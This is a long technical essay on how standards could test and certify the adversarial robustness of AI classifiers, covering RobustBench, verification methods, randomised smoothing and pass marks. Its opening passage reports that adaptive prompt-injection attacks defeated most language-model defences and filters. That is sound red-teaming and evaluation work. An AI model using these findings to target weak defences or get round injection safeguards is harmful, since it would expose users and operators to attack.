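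Adaptive attacks succeeded most of the time against defences of quite different designs. Two defences that rely on extra instructions to the model let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard collection but over 95% of adaptive ones. For a model specially trained to resist planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with the standard attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Filters that screen text for attacks did little better, although one of the four held the adaptive success rate to 71%.

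One defence runs the model a second time with a hidden test request and compares the results. Attackers who didn't know about the defence succeeded 76% of the time, and those who knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy helped a little, but not enough for a buyer to rely on it.

People were still better than programs at attacking AI systems. In a competition with more than 500 participants, humans broke every scenario in a selected subset, while an automated search broke 69%. The effort wasn't equal, because the participants' combined work was compared with a single automated method. Still, the result means that an assessor can't treat a failed automated search as strong evidence of safety.

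Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. Athalye and colleagues take the same view of image classifiers, arguing that a defence is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. This approach suits image tests well, since the search for an attack needs little computing power and its results usually level off. The search has no comparable end point for language models, and a defence that takes attackers several weeks to break may be worth having. Nasr and colleagues' results can't identify such a defence, because they measured whether attacks succeeded and not how much effort they took. Their success rates also come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the twelve defences against each other.

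A test can also be scored wrongly, because developers often use another model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and that model can be fooled. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, and a standard could reasonably require this for at least a sample.

### A fixed suite or an adaptive test

A fixed suite tests every provider's system against the same attacks. It costs little to run, two laboratories should get nearly the same result, and nobody has to rely on the tester to devise good attacks. But developers can tune a system to the known attacks, or happen to choose a design that defeats them without being robust.

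An adaptive test is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but it requires skilled testers, and one laboratory may find a weakness that another misses. Whether a provider passes could then depend on which laboratory it hires. Results vary mostly because testers find different attacks. But once a tester has found an attack and saved the code and the altered inputs, anyone with the same model can repeat it.

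Tramèr and colleagues insist that adaptive attacks can't be automated, while Croce and Hein want a procedure that needs no tuning. Both approaches have been tried on a defence designed to make gradients useless by keeping only the strongest signals in each layer of the network. Its developers reported 52.4% accuracy for one version, which Croce and Hein's AutoAttack lowered to 18.5%. Running Square Attack with thirty restarts instead of one lowered it to 7.4%. For another version, Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack by hand that lowered accuracy from 50% to 0.16%.

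AutoAttack showed that the published figure was badly wrong, and the system would have failed any sensible pass mark, but the attack couldn't accurately measure the robustness that remained. A fixed suite can therefore establish that a system fails, but how far a pass can be trusted depends on how well the suite's attacks suit the system.

#### How RobustBench combines them

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets out rules that use both kinds of test. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the RobustBench leaderboard the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness. The leaderboard runs AutoAttack on every model and adds several safeguards.

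RobustBench excludes models on which AutoAttack is unreliable: those whose gradients are generally zero, those that make random choices while classifying, and those that run an optimisation procedure for each input. The software also flags a model if Square Attack lowers its accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished, since a black-box attack shouldn't find much that they missed. A flagged model needs an adaptive test. Anyone may submit a stronger attack on any model, and the leaderboard shows both the AutoAttack accuracy and the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

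On 2 April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at 8/255 was by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 73.71% under attack. The second-place entry, MeanSparse, adds a filtering step to that same model after training. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, about a point and a half above the original model, but an attack adapted to the filtering step lowers its score to 73.10%, slightly below the original model.

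The ranking also reversed on CIFAR-100, a similar set of pictures with 100 labels. According to RobustBench, MeanSparse scores 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under an adapted attack, while the model it builds on scores 42.66%. A buyer using only AutoAttack would have ranked the two models in the wrong order both times.

#### Rules for a standard

The RobustBench leaderboard excludes models that are hard to test, but a standard has to cover whatever providers sell. The standard would therefore have to require an adaptive test for the excluded models. Otherwise a provider could avoid the stronger test by adding a random step to its product.

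For image classifiers, a workable rule would be to test every system with AutoAttack or an equivalent suite and check the convergence results and the warning signs. A system that fails needs no further testing. A system that passes would also need an adaptive test if any warning sign appeared, if it contains anything beyond an ordinary trained network, or if an error could cause serious harm. The tester should get the parameters, the code and a full description of the defence. The final score should count an image as broken if any attack in either stage succeeded on it.

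No attack suite for language models is yet as dependable as AutoAttack. Testing with a fixed set of prompts can still catch careless developers and show whether an update has made a model easier to attack, but a standard should judge the system on attacks by people who know the defence and have a stated number of hours to break it.

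## Stating what a robustness guarantee covers

An adaptive test finds only the attacks its testers think of. A mathematical proof covers every change in the permitted set, so no later attack within that set can overturn it. But the prover has to choose the set before starting, and the proof doesn't cover anything outside it.

### Interval bound propagation on a tiny network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the proof method that needs the least computation. It replaces each input value with the range an attacker could give it, then calculates the range that every later value in the network can take.

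An invented network with two inputs and two neurons shows the steps. Its neurons use ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad m=0.25-h_1-h_2$$

Here m is the margin, the score of the correct label minus the score of the only other label. The network answers correctly when m is positive. At the input (0.5, 0.5), both neurons give 0, so the margin is 0.25. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker can move each coordinate to any value from 0.4 to 0.6.

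For a layer with weights W and constants b, IBP computes the centre c and half-width r of each range:

$$c' = Wc+b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

The first neuron's range has a centre of 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 and a half-width of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so it runs from −0.2 to 0.2 before ReLU and from 0 to 0.2 after it. The second neuron has the same range. IBP's lower bound on the margin is therefore 0.25 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.15, and the proof fails.

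The network is in fact safe at this budget. The first neuron reaches 0.2 only if x₂ is 0.6, and the second only if x₂ is 0.4. IBP adds these two worst cases even though they can't happen together, because it doesn't track the input the neurons share. In a deep network this overestimate grows from layer to layer, so IBP usually proves very little about a network not trained for it.

### Tighter relaxations and complete verification

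A linear relaxation keeps part of the connection between neurons by bounding each one with a straight line instead of a fixed number. If the value a going into a ReLU lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the output never exceeds 0.5a + 0.1. Adding this bound for both neurons gives

$$h_1+h_2 \;\le\; 0.5(x_1+x_2-1)+0.5(x_1-x_2)+0.2 \;=\; x_1-0.3$$

The shared input x₂ cancels out. Since x₁ is at most 0.6, the sum is at most 0.3 and the margin is at least −0.05. This bound is closer to a proof but still isn't one, because it allows a negative margin.

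Complete verification gets the exact answer by splitting the problem into cases. Each ReLU is either off, outputting 0, or on, outputting its input. If at most one neuron is on, the sum is at most 0.2. If both are on, the sum is (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ − 1, which is also at most 0.2. The margin is at least 0.05 in every case, so the proof succeeds.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | At ε = 0.1 | Proves every budget below |
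|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.25 − 4ε | −0.15 | 0.0625 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.25 − 3ε | −0.05 | 0.083 |
| Complete verification | 0.25 − 2ε | 0.05 | 0.125 |

So the same network has three different guaranteed budgets, depending on the tool. If either of the first two methods fails to prove robustness, an adversarial example may or may not exist. Complete verification, given enough time, finds either a proof or an adversarial example.

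IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice. A linear relaxation takes more because it traces each neuron's bounds back through the earlier layers. Complete verification may have to consider 2ⁿ cases for n undecided neurons, and the problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Practical tools use branch and bound. They split one neuron at a time, apply a relaxation to each half, and drop any half that the relaxation proves.

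Verification can still take a long time. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, by Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), verifying one method's models on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours, and the same models still ranked highest. Most of the extra time had gone to pictures that did not affect the comparison.

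#### The 2026 verification competition

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs verification tools on common problems and equally priced hardware. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong result. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools, of which these were the top five in the main track:

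| Tool | Score | Problems solved | Wrong results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |

The last column matters most for a standard, because a bug in the program that produced a proof can make the proof wrong. Vibecheck had no recorded errors, even though its developer describes it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote much of the code. Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955. One set of problems, SoundnessBench, contains networks with hidden adversarial examples that PGD has trouble finding, so any tool that claims to prove robustness on those problems probably has a bug.

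An assessor shouldn't have to trust the verification tool. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Until tools do this, also using a second verifier built on different code is a reasonable precaution for high-risk systems.

### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 asks for

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the international standard for applying such proofs to neural networks. It describes three steps: model the network mathematically, state the requirement mathematically, and apply a formal method. The result is a proof, a counterexample, or an inconclusive outcome.

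The closest thing to a robustness requirement is the "stability criterion", which tests whether the output stays the same across a set of inputs. The developer must define at least the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the expected property. The inputs must have clearly defined attributes, which should have limits. A threat model does roughly the same when it specifies the permitted changes and their size.

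The clause that defines these criteria sets no ε. In its example, every rotation of a car picture within 5 degrees must still give "car", but the 5 degrees are only illustrative. The developer therefore picks the number, much as in the draft of Part 3 on statistical tests. The definition does not rule out a budget of 0.1 out of 255, a change too small for an ordinary image file to store.

Two other ISO/IEC provisions are more useful. The first requires anyone comparing networks on stability to use the same task, domain and objective, which rules out comparing one product's result at 2/255 with another's at 8/255. The second allows an open-ended test that looks for the largest region in which the network's answer is stable. A buyer would learn more from a table of these regions than from a pass at a budget the developer chose.

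### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gets a guarantee without looking inside the network. The developer adds random noise to a picture many times, runs the ordinary classifier on each noisy copy, and takes the most frequent label as the answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ for every colour value. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the classifier gives the winning label with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then no change with an L2 distance below R alters the vote:

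$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

A share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. The attacker's change shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. For a given p, the most fragile classifier has a flat boundary between the labels at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the picture. Shifting the copies that far toward the boundary puts half of them on the wrong side and ties the vote. If the boundary has any other shape but the same p, the attacker must shift the copies at least as far to tie the vote.

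With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so the guaranteed L2 radius R is about 0.64. An L∞ change of ε can have an L2 distance of up to ε√d, and √d is about 55.4 on CIFAR-10, so the guarantee covers an L∞ budget of only 0.64 / 55.4, or about 2.9/255. A provider can't use this result to claim L∞ robustness at 8/255, even though 0.64 is much larger than 8/255 (about 0.03).

#### The number of samples caps the radius

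Nobody knows p exactly. The developer estimates it from n noisy copies and uses a lower bound that is wrong with probability at most α. Even if all n copies get the same label, the bound is only α^(1/n). This puts a ceiling on the radius however good the classifier is. With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001 the ceilings are:

| Noisy copies per picture | Highest possible bound on p | Largest L2 radius | L∞ budget covered on CIFAR-10 |
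|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.2 | 5.7/255 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.6 | 7.4/255 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.9 | 8.8/255 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.2 | 10.0/255 |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds only about 0.3 to the radius. To support a claim at 8/255, more than 27,000 noisy copies of a picture would all have to get the same label.

More noise also raises the ceiling. With σ = 1.0, a p of about 0.96 would be enough for 8/255. But the noise's standard deviation would then equal the whole range from black to white, and very few classifiers can recognise a tiny photograph through that much noise.

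#### Why larger pictures make it worse

On a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, where √d is about 388, the same L2 radius of 0.64 covers an L∞ budget of only 0.4/255, less than the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The guarantee still limits what an attacker can do by changing a few pixels a lot, but it doesn't cover an attack that changes every value by a single step.

Choosing another kind of noise doesn't solve this. In *Random Smoothing Might Be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for a fixed L∞ budget, the variance of the noise in almost every pixel has to grow in proportion to the number of input values. Their result applies to methods that must work with any classifier, so a method that uses information about a particular network might do better. Smoothing is still the wrong choice for a standard with an L∞ budget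 on large images, and it suits L2 budgets much better.

### Training a model so that proofs succeed

Adversarial training makes a model hard to break but usually also hard to verify. Certified training includes the proof method in the training loss. In the simplest version, the developer uses interval bound propagation (IBP) to compute a lower bound on the margin for each training image, then adjusts the parameters to raise that bound.

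Models trained with tighter relaxations consistently do worse than models trained with IBP. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite an explanation that tighter bounds make the loss less continuous and harder to optimise. Pure IBP training, however, greatly reduces the model's accuracy in order to keep its ranges narrow.

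Newer methods therefore combine IBP with an attack. SABR runs PGD to find a damaging point within the budget, then computes IBP bounds over a small box containing that point instead of over the whole permitted set. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of two losses:

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{PGD}}$$

(This α is a weight, unrelated to the error rate in smoothing.) The true worst-case loss lies between the two, since PGD may underestimate it and IBP may overestimate it. Neither an average of them nor a bound over a small box is a guaranteed upper bound. The training loss therefore does not prove that the model is robust, and the developer has to run a verifier on the finished model.

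A poor choice of training attack can leave the developer with a less accurate model or fewer proofs, but because of that separation, it can't create a false proof if the verifier is sound.

The attack still has a large effect on the result. Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically through the settings of several methods and found that the number of PGD steps and the size of the attack's budget were among the most influential for SABR. Training at a larger ε than the one used in the final check also helped control the balance between ordinary and certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, better settings raised MTL-IBP's certified accuracy from 27.7% to 30.7% and its ordinary accuracy from 36.0% to 39.8%. These settings differed mainly in using scaled budgets and putting less weight on the IBP loss. No method was best in every case. At small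 budgets, SABR tended to keep more ordinary accuracy, and MTL-IBP gave the most proofs.

The latest variants replace the attack part of the loss. In AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues first train a "teacher" model adversarially, then train a second model so that its outputs on attacked images match the teacher's outputs on clean ones, with an IBP loss added. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) proposes a rival method, CC-Dist, which copies the teacher's internal features instead of its outputs, along with versions for SABR and MTL-IBP.

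Melis and colleagues compared CC-Dist and AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, using the same teacher for both. CC-Dist had higher accuracy under AutoAttack (70.0% against 68.4%), but AD-CERT had higher certified accuracy (65.2% against 59.8%). Which method ranks higher therefore depends on which of these a standard measures. Much of the gap in certified accuracy may come from tuning, because the comparison used settings chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist's developers had reported 64.6% with their own settings.

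### Certified accuracy at several budgets

Melis and colleagues report both bounds for the same models, which few papers do. The last two columns describe the adversarially trained teachers, which have the same architecture. All figures are percentages.

| Data and L∞ budget | AD-CERT, no attack | AD-CERT, AutoAttack | AD-CERT, certified | Teacher, no attack | Teacher, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
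| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 98.5 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.9 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 99.4 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 | 88.7 | 72.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 | 73.6 | 42.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.1 | 31.1 | 28.2 | 46.8 | 33.2 |

The two bounds are close for the AD-CERT models, so their true robustness is known fairly precisely. At 8/255 it is between 35.8% and 36.7%. Melis and colleagues put the teachers' certified accuracy at about zero, because the verifier could not prove robustness on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are weak evidence for a single model, since one with 25% certified accuracy would fail on all ten about one time in eighteen, but all five teachers gave the same result.

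The guarantee reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the teacher classifies 73.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, and the AD-CERT model 53.7%. The teacher is also five points more accurate under AutoAttack. A buyer who insists on proof at this budget gets certainty about roughly a third of the pictures, but the model makes more mistakes in ordinary use and probably more under attack. On MNIST at 0.1, the guarantee barely reduces accuracy.

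Other recent deterministic proofs certify somewhat higher accuracy at some attack budgets. Ladner and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 model with 66.0% certified accuracy at 2/255. At 8/255, the highest certified accuracy in the comparison by Melis and colleagues is 40.4%, for SortNet, a network whose design prevents its scores from changing faster than its input. The best model on RobustBench keeps 73.7% accuracy under attack at that budget, so certified accuracy is still well below the accuracy measured in tests.

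The gap shows little sign of closing at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues got 35.4% from plain IBP, the oldest of these methods, just by tuning it properly. That is within half a percentage point of AD-CERT's result. They conclude that progress at larger budgets has stalled.

#### Undecided pictures and tuned scores

A time limit can reverse a ranking. Two of the models that Ladner and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 differ mainly in width:

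| Model | Certified (%) | Verifier ran out of time (%) | True robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.0 | 6.6 | 66.0 to 72.6 |
| Wide | 60.3 | 14.3 | 60.3 to 74.6 |

The wide model's certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but it could be the more robust of the two. Trying to verify its 1,433 undecided pictures alone took nearly 400 hours. A report of certified accuracy should therefore include the time limit and the share of pictures left undecided.

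Researchers also commonly choose training settings based on test-set results. Kaulen and colleagues did this to keep their results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate validation images and got worse results in every case at 2/255 and in almost every case at 8/255. The individual proofs remain correct, but the reported percentage overstates how often a proof would succeed on new images. A conformity assessment should use images that the developer has never seen.

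### How a true guarantee can mislead

A correct guarantee can still mislead a buyer, most simply when its budget is tiny. One VNN-COMP problem set covers a moving camera in an indoor robot, a realistic kind of change, but its budgets are on the order of a rotation of 0.00025 degrees or a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot's own motors could easily shake the camera more than that. Defenders of such work reply, fairly, that the set exists to measure progress in the tools and that a small proven budget is better than none. But "verified against camera motion" in a sales brochure would still give customers a false impression, so the claim has to state the size of the budget.

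A guarantee can also cover the wrong family of attacks. A proof for L∞ changes of up to 8/255 does not cover stickers or rotations. In principle, the provider can address this with another proof, because bound propagation works for any set of changes that can be enclosed in ranges, such as ISO/IEC's 5-degree rotation. Enclosing the changes can be hard for text. In the safeNLP problems, researchers turn a sentence and a collection of its rewordings into lists of 30 numbers, draw the smallest box around them, and use a verifier to try to prove that every point in the box gets the same label. The proof covers the whole box, but a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside it, so calling the model "robust to paraphrase" would overstate the guarantee.

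Most guarantees are also local, since each proof concerns one picture and its surroundings. There are three replies to this, and they suit different systems:

- If the test pictures are a random sample of what the system will meet, statistics extend the result. With 550 of 1,000 pictures certified, the share among similar pictures is 55%, give or take about three points. This fails if customers send a different kind of picture.
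- The system can attempt a proof for each new input while in use, which is practical with IBP, and refer the input to a person if the proof fails. Such a proof shows that the answer is stable. It doesn't show that the answer is right, because nobody has labelled the new picture.
- For small networks with meaningful inputs, a proof can be global. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have only five inputs, such as the positions and speeds of the aircraft. Verifiers can check a rule for whole ranges of those inputs. An image with thousands of pixel values offers no such ranges to write down.

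A certificate from smoothing has a small chance of being wrong. With α = 0.001, a developer who certifies 10,000 pictures should expect up to ten false certificates. This is the easiest problem to fix, because if all the noisy copies agree, lowering the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius. Shipping the underlying classifier without the noise and the vote would be a more serious mistake, because the guarantee applies only to the outcome of the vote.

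A proof that is sound on paper can fail on real hardware, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while hardware rounds after every operation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports counterexamples that made a network fail on one machine but not on another. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed by no more than a millionth, the number of wrong results for one tool, SobolBox, rose from 55 to 437. In 2026 they specified the software versions and stopped allowing any tolerance on the input, but they admit that a borderline case can still be judged either way.

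In practice, rounding matters only near the boundary. In the tiny network above, the proven margin of 0.05 is far larger than any rounding error in two additions. A standard could require every proof to clear a small positive margin instead of zero, or accept only verifiers that account for rounding, as PyRAT's developers say theirs does. The provider also has to verify the version it ships. If it compresses the network to run on a phone, the parameters change and the old proofs no longer apply.

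Finally, the proof covers only the model, which is one part of the system the customer buys. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) found that standards mostly define robustness for whole AI systems, but researchers mostly assess the model alone. A guarantee for the model may not hold for the system. Suppose a border gate's software triples the contrast of each photograph before passing it to the classifier. An attacker who changes the photograph by 2/255 then changes the classifier's input by up to 6/255, so a guarantee for the classifier at 2/255 no longer applies. The provider could include the contrast step in the proof, since it is simple arithmetic. Including the lens, the lighting or the guard who can override the gate would be much harder, so those parts still need physical tests.

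### A guarantee in one sentence

A complete statement gives the exact model, the inputs checked, the permitted changes and their size, the method, and the cases where the proof failed. A smoothed classifier also needs σ, the number of noisy copies and the error rate. With the published figures for the standard-width model at 2/255, and with the file name and type of arithmetic filled in as examples, a provider could write:

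> The verifier α,β-CROWN has proved that the classifier in the file model-7.onnx correctly labels 6,604 of the 10,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set, even if an attacker changes any or all of a picture's 3,072 colour values by up to 2 out of 255. The proofs used 32-bit arithmetic and took no more than 1,000 seconds per picture. The classifier fails on another 2,738 pictures, either unchanged or after a change within that limit, and the verifier reached no result on the remaining 658. The guarantee does not cover other pictures, other kinds of change, other versions of the classifier, or the camera and software that supply its input.

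## Setting the pass mark and keeping it current

If a verifier proves 6,604 of 10,000 pictures safe, someone still has to decide whether that is enough. A committee can decide in advance by setting a pass mark. To do this, it has to specify how the tester combines several attacks and how many pictures the test uses, and estimate how much harm the remaining failures could do.

### Average and worst-case scores

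IEEE 3129, in full IEEE's *Standard for Robustness Testing and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Image Recognition* (2023), recommends two scores for adversarial attacks. Let a_ij be 1 if the service still classifies picture i correctly under attack j, and 0 if it doesn't. With M pictures and K attacks,

$$\text{average}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}a_{ij},\qquad \text{worst case}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\prod_{j=1}^{K}a_{ij}$$

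The product on the right is 1 only if the picture survives every attack. Suppose three attacks leave accuracies of 90%, 88% and 20%, and the tester then adds seven weak attacks that each leave 90%.

| Attacks | Average (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 66.0 | 0 to 20 |
| Ten | 82.8 | 0 to 20 |

The worst-case score can't exceed 20%, because 80% of the pictures fail under the strongest attack. It will be lower if the other attacks break some of the remaining pictures. If the pass mark is an average of 70%, the service fails when tested with three attacks and passes when tested with ten, although nobody has changed the service.

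A pass mark should use the worst-case score, because a real attacker can pick whichever attack works. The average score describes an attacker who picks at random. The IEEE standard recommends both scores but requires neither, and it lets the parties choose the attacks, so a provider can add weak attacks to raise its average and still follow the standard. The standard's clause on adversarial tests names the two scores for ordinary image corruption, such as fog, evidently by mistake for the adversarial ones.

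Adding an attack can lower a worst-case score but never raise it, so a service tested against 28 attacks may look worse than one tested against two. Scores would be comparable if every tester ran the same minimum list of attacks and reported any extra ones on a separate line. Publishing the accuracy under each attack would also help developers see which attack lowered the score most.

A standard also has to specify the denominator. If a classifier labels 80% of pictures correctly without an attack, and the attack makes it mislabel a quarter of those, its robust accuracy is 60% of all pictures, while the attack's success rate is 25% of the pictures it had labeled correctly. A provider could describe the same result more flatteringly by reporting that "75% of attacks failed". IEEE's formulas count every picture, including those the service gets wrong without an attack.

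### Sampling error

A test on a sample of pictures only estimates the score on all similar pictures. For a score p on n randomly chosen pictures, the 95% margin is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a robust accuracy of 60%, the margin of error is about 1 percentage point with 10,000 pictures, 3 points with 1,000 and nearly 10 points with 100.

If the pass mark is 60%, a system whose true score is exactly 60% passes about half the time. To be 95% confident that the true score is at least 60%, the tester should require about 626 correct pictures out of 1,000, or 6,081 out of 10,000. A larger test therefore helps a good provider, whose system can pass with a smaller margin above 60%.

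Repeated testing undoes this protection. A system with a true score of 58% has about a one-in-ten chance of reaching 60% on 1,000 pictures. If the provider tries five fresh samples and reports the best, the chance rises to about 40%. The standard should require the provider to register each test before running it and report every result.

IEEE recommends at least 10,000 pictures and requires the tester to use the same pictures for the attacks. With a limit of 10,000 queries per picture, one query-based attack could need 100 million queries, which may be impractical for a slow commercial service. A smaller sample is a reasonable compromise if the pass mark includes the wider margin.

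The margin accounts only for chance variation in which pictures are sampled. A weak attack can still inflate the score by 50 points, however many pictures the tester uses.

### Deriving the mark from tolerable harm

The mark itself should come from an estimate of harm. Suppose that attackers cause A attacked encounters a year, that other safeguards miss a share s of the system's errors, and that the public will tolerate H harmful failures a year. The highest acceptable failure rate is then

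$$f_{\max}=\frac{H}{A\,s}$$

and the pass mark is 1 − f_max. For an invented traffic-sign classifier, the other safeguards might be a map with stored speed limits, automatic braking and the driver. With H = 4 for the whole fleet, the results vary widely:

| Attacked encounters a year | Errors that other safeguards miss (%) | Robust accuracy needed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | No minimum |
| 500 | 2 | 60 |
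| 500 | 10 | 92 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 96 |

In the first row, the other safeguards alone keep the harm within the limit. In the last row, the classifier needs 96% robust accuracy because attacks are ten times as common as in the second row.

The number of attacks is the hardest input to estimate, and it can change overnight if someone posts a working sticker design online. The share of attacks that other safeguards miss is easier to measure, but only if the safeguards fail independently. If the map gets its speed limits from the same classifier running in other cars, the map may contain the same mistake.

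The formula also assumes that attackers hit signs at random. An attacker who can try designs beforehand will choose a sign and a sticker from the 40% of cases that work, so the system will fail close to 100% of the time against that attacker. A pass mark of 60% offers little protection against such people, so most of the protection has to come from the other safeguards.

The calculation is still useful despite these weaknesses. A committee that publishes its values of A, s and H lets outsiders dispute specific numbers, and it can recalculate the mark when incident reports come in. If the committee can't agree on the number of attacks, it can use the highest plausible number and check whether the resulting mark is attainable.

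### The cost in ordinary accuracy

A higher pass mark usually makes the product perform worse when nobody is attacking it. *VanillaBench* measures this loss of performance for 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard. It compares each model's accuracy on unaltered pictures with that of the best ordinary model and, where possible, with that of an ordinary model of the same or a similar design.

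| Data and budget | Robust models | Mean loss against best ordinary model (points) | Mean loss against similar design (points) | Loss of the ten most robust against best ordinary model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

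Comparing robust and ordinary models of the same design is the fairer way to measure how much accuracy is lost to robustness, since the best ordinary models also differ in other ways. The comparison is approximate because about half the matches use a related network with a published accuracy. With exact matches alone, the loss on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points instead of 17.5.

The loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures that comes with robustness has shrunk over time. On ImageNet, robust models from 2019 averaged 62.6% accuracy on unaltered pictures, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%. Some designs avoid most of the loss. One entry on RobustBench mixes the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one. It classifies 95.23% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, slightly more than the leaderboard's ordinary model at 94.78%, and its accuracy under attack is 68.06%. However, it requires running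 several networks instead of one.

Goodfellow settles the trade-off by how often attacks occur, which gives a break-even point. If the robust model loses d percentage points of ordinary accuracy and is r% accurate under attack, while the ordinary model gets every attacked input wrong, the robust model makes fewer errors overall once the share of attacked inputs exceeds d / (d + r).

| Robust model on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary model it replaces | Break-even share of attacked inputs (%) |
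|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 87.14% ordinary and 44.04% robust | RobustBench's, 94.78% | 14.8 |
| Current leader, 93.68% ordinary and 73.71% robust | RobustBench's, 94.78% | 1.5 |
| Current leader | Best known, 99.50% | 7.3 |

The last row assumes that the best ordinary model's accuracy also falls to zero under attack, and all three rows count every error as equally harmful. Better training methods have greatly reduced the accuracy lost in making a model robust, but a provider who could otherwise use the best ordinary model still gives up a lot of accuracy.

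Because of this trade-off, a standard should set a minimum for ordinary accuracy as well as robust accuracy. Otherwise a provider could reach the robustness mark with a classifier that misreads far more signs when there is no attack.

### Marks that no system reaches

The harm calculation may produce a pass mark that no classifier can meet. On RobustBench, the best CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 is more than 20 points below the 96% in the traffic-sign example, and the best CIFAR-100 result is 42.66%. Traffic signs could be easier or harder than either dataset, so a committee would need a round of trial tests to find out what is attainable.

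People who favour keeping the high mark point out that passing a mark based on harm shows that the remaining harm is tolerable. If a committee lowers the mark from 96% to 70% because the best products reach 74%, a pass shows only that a product is close to the best on the market, and buyers will probably assume it shows more. A demanding mark also gives developers a reason to improve their products.

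Opponents reply that a standard nobody can meet is useless to buyers, who will go on buying untested products. An unattainable mark also tends to select the wrong products, because any product that passes does so through measurement error. If the mark for CIFAR-10 were 75% under AutoAttack, for example, MeanSparse would be the only leaderboard entry to pass, and it would fail once a tester adapted the attack to its extra filter.

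The committee would do better to keep the number from the harm calculation and let providers meet it in other ways. A car maker whose classifier reaches only 60% could add an independent safeguard, so that fewer errors cause harm, or have the classifier advise the driver instead of controlling the speed. If neither is enough, the system isn't ready for that use, and the standard should make this plain. The committee can publish graded levels below the mark for buyers who only want to compare products, as long as nobody presents the lower grades as proof of safety.

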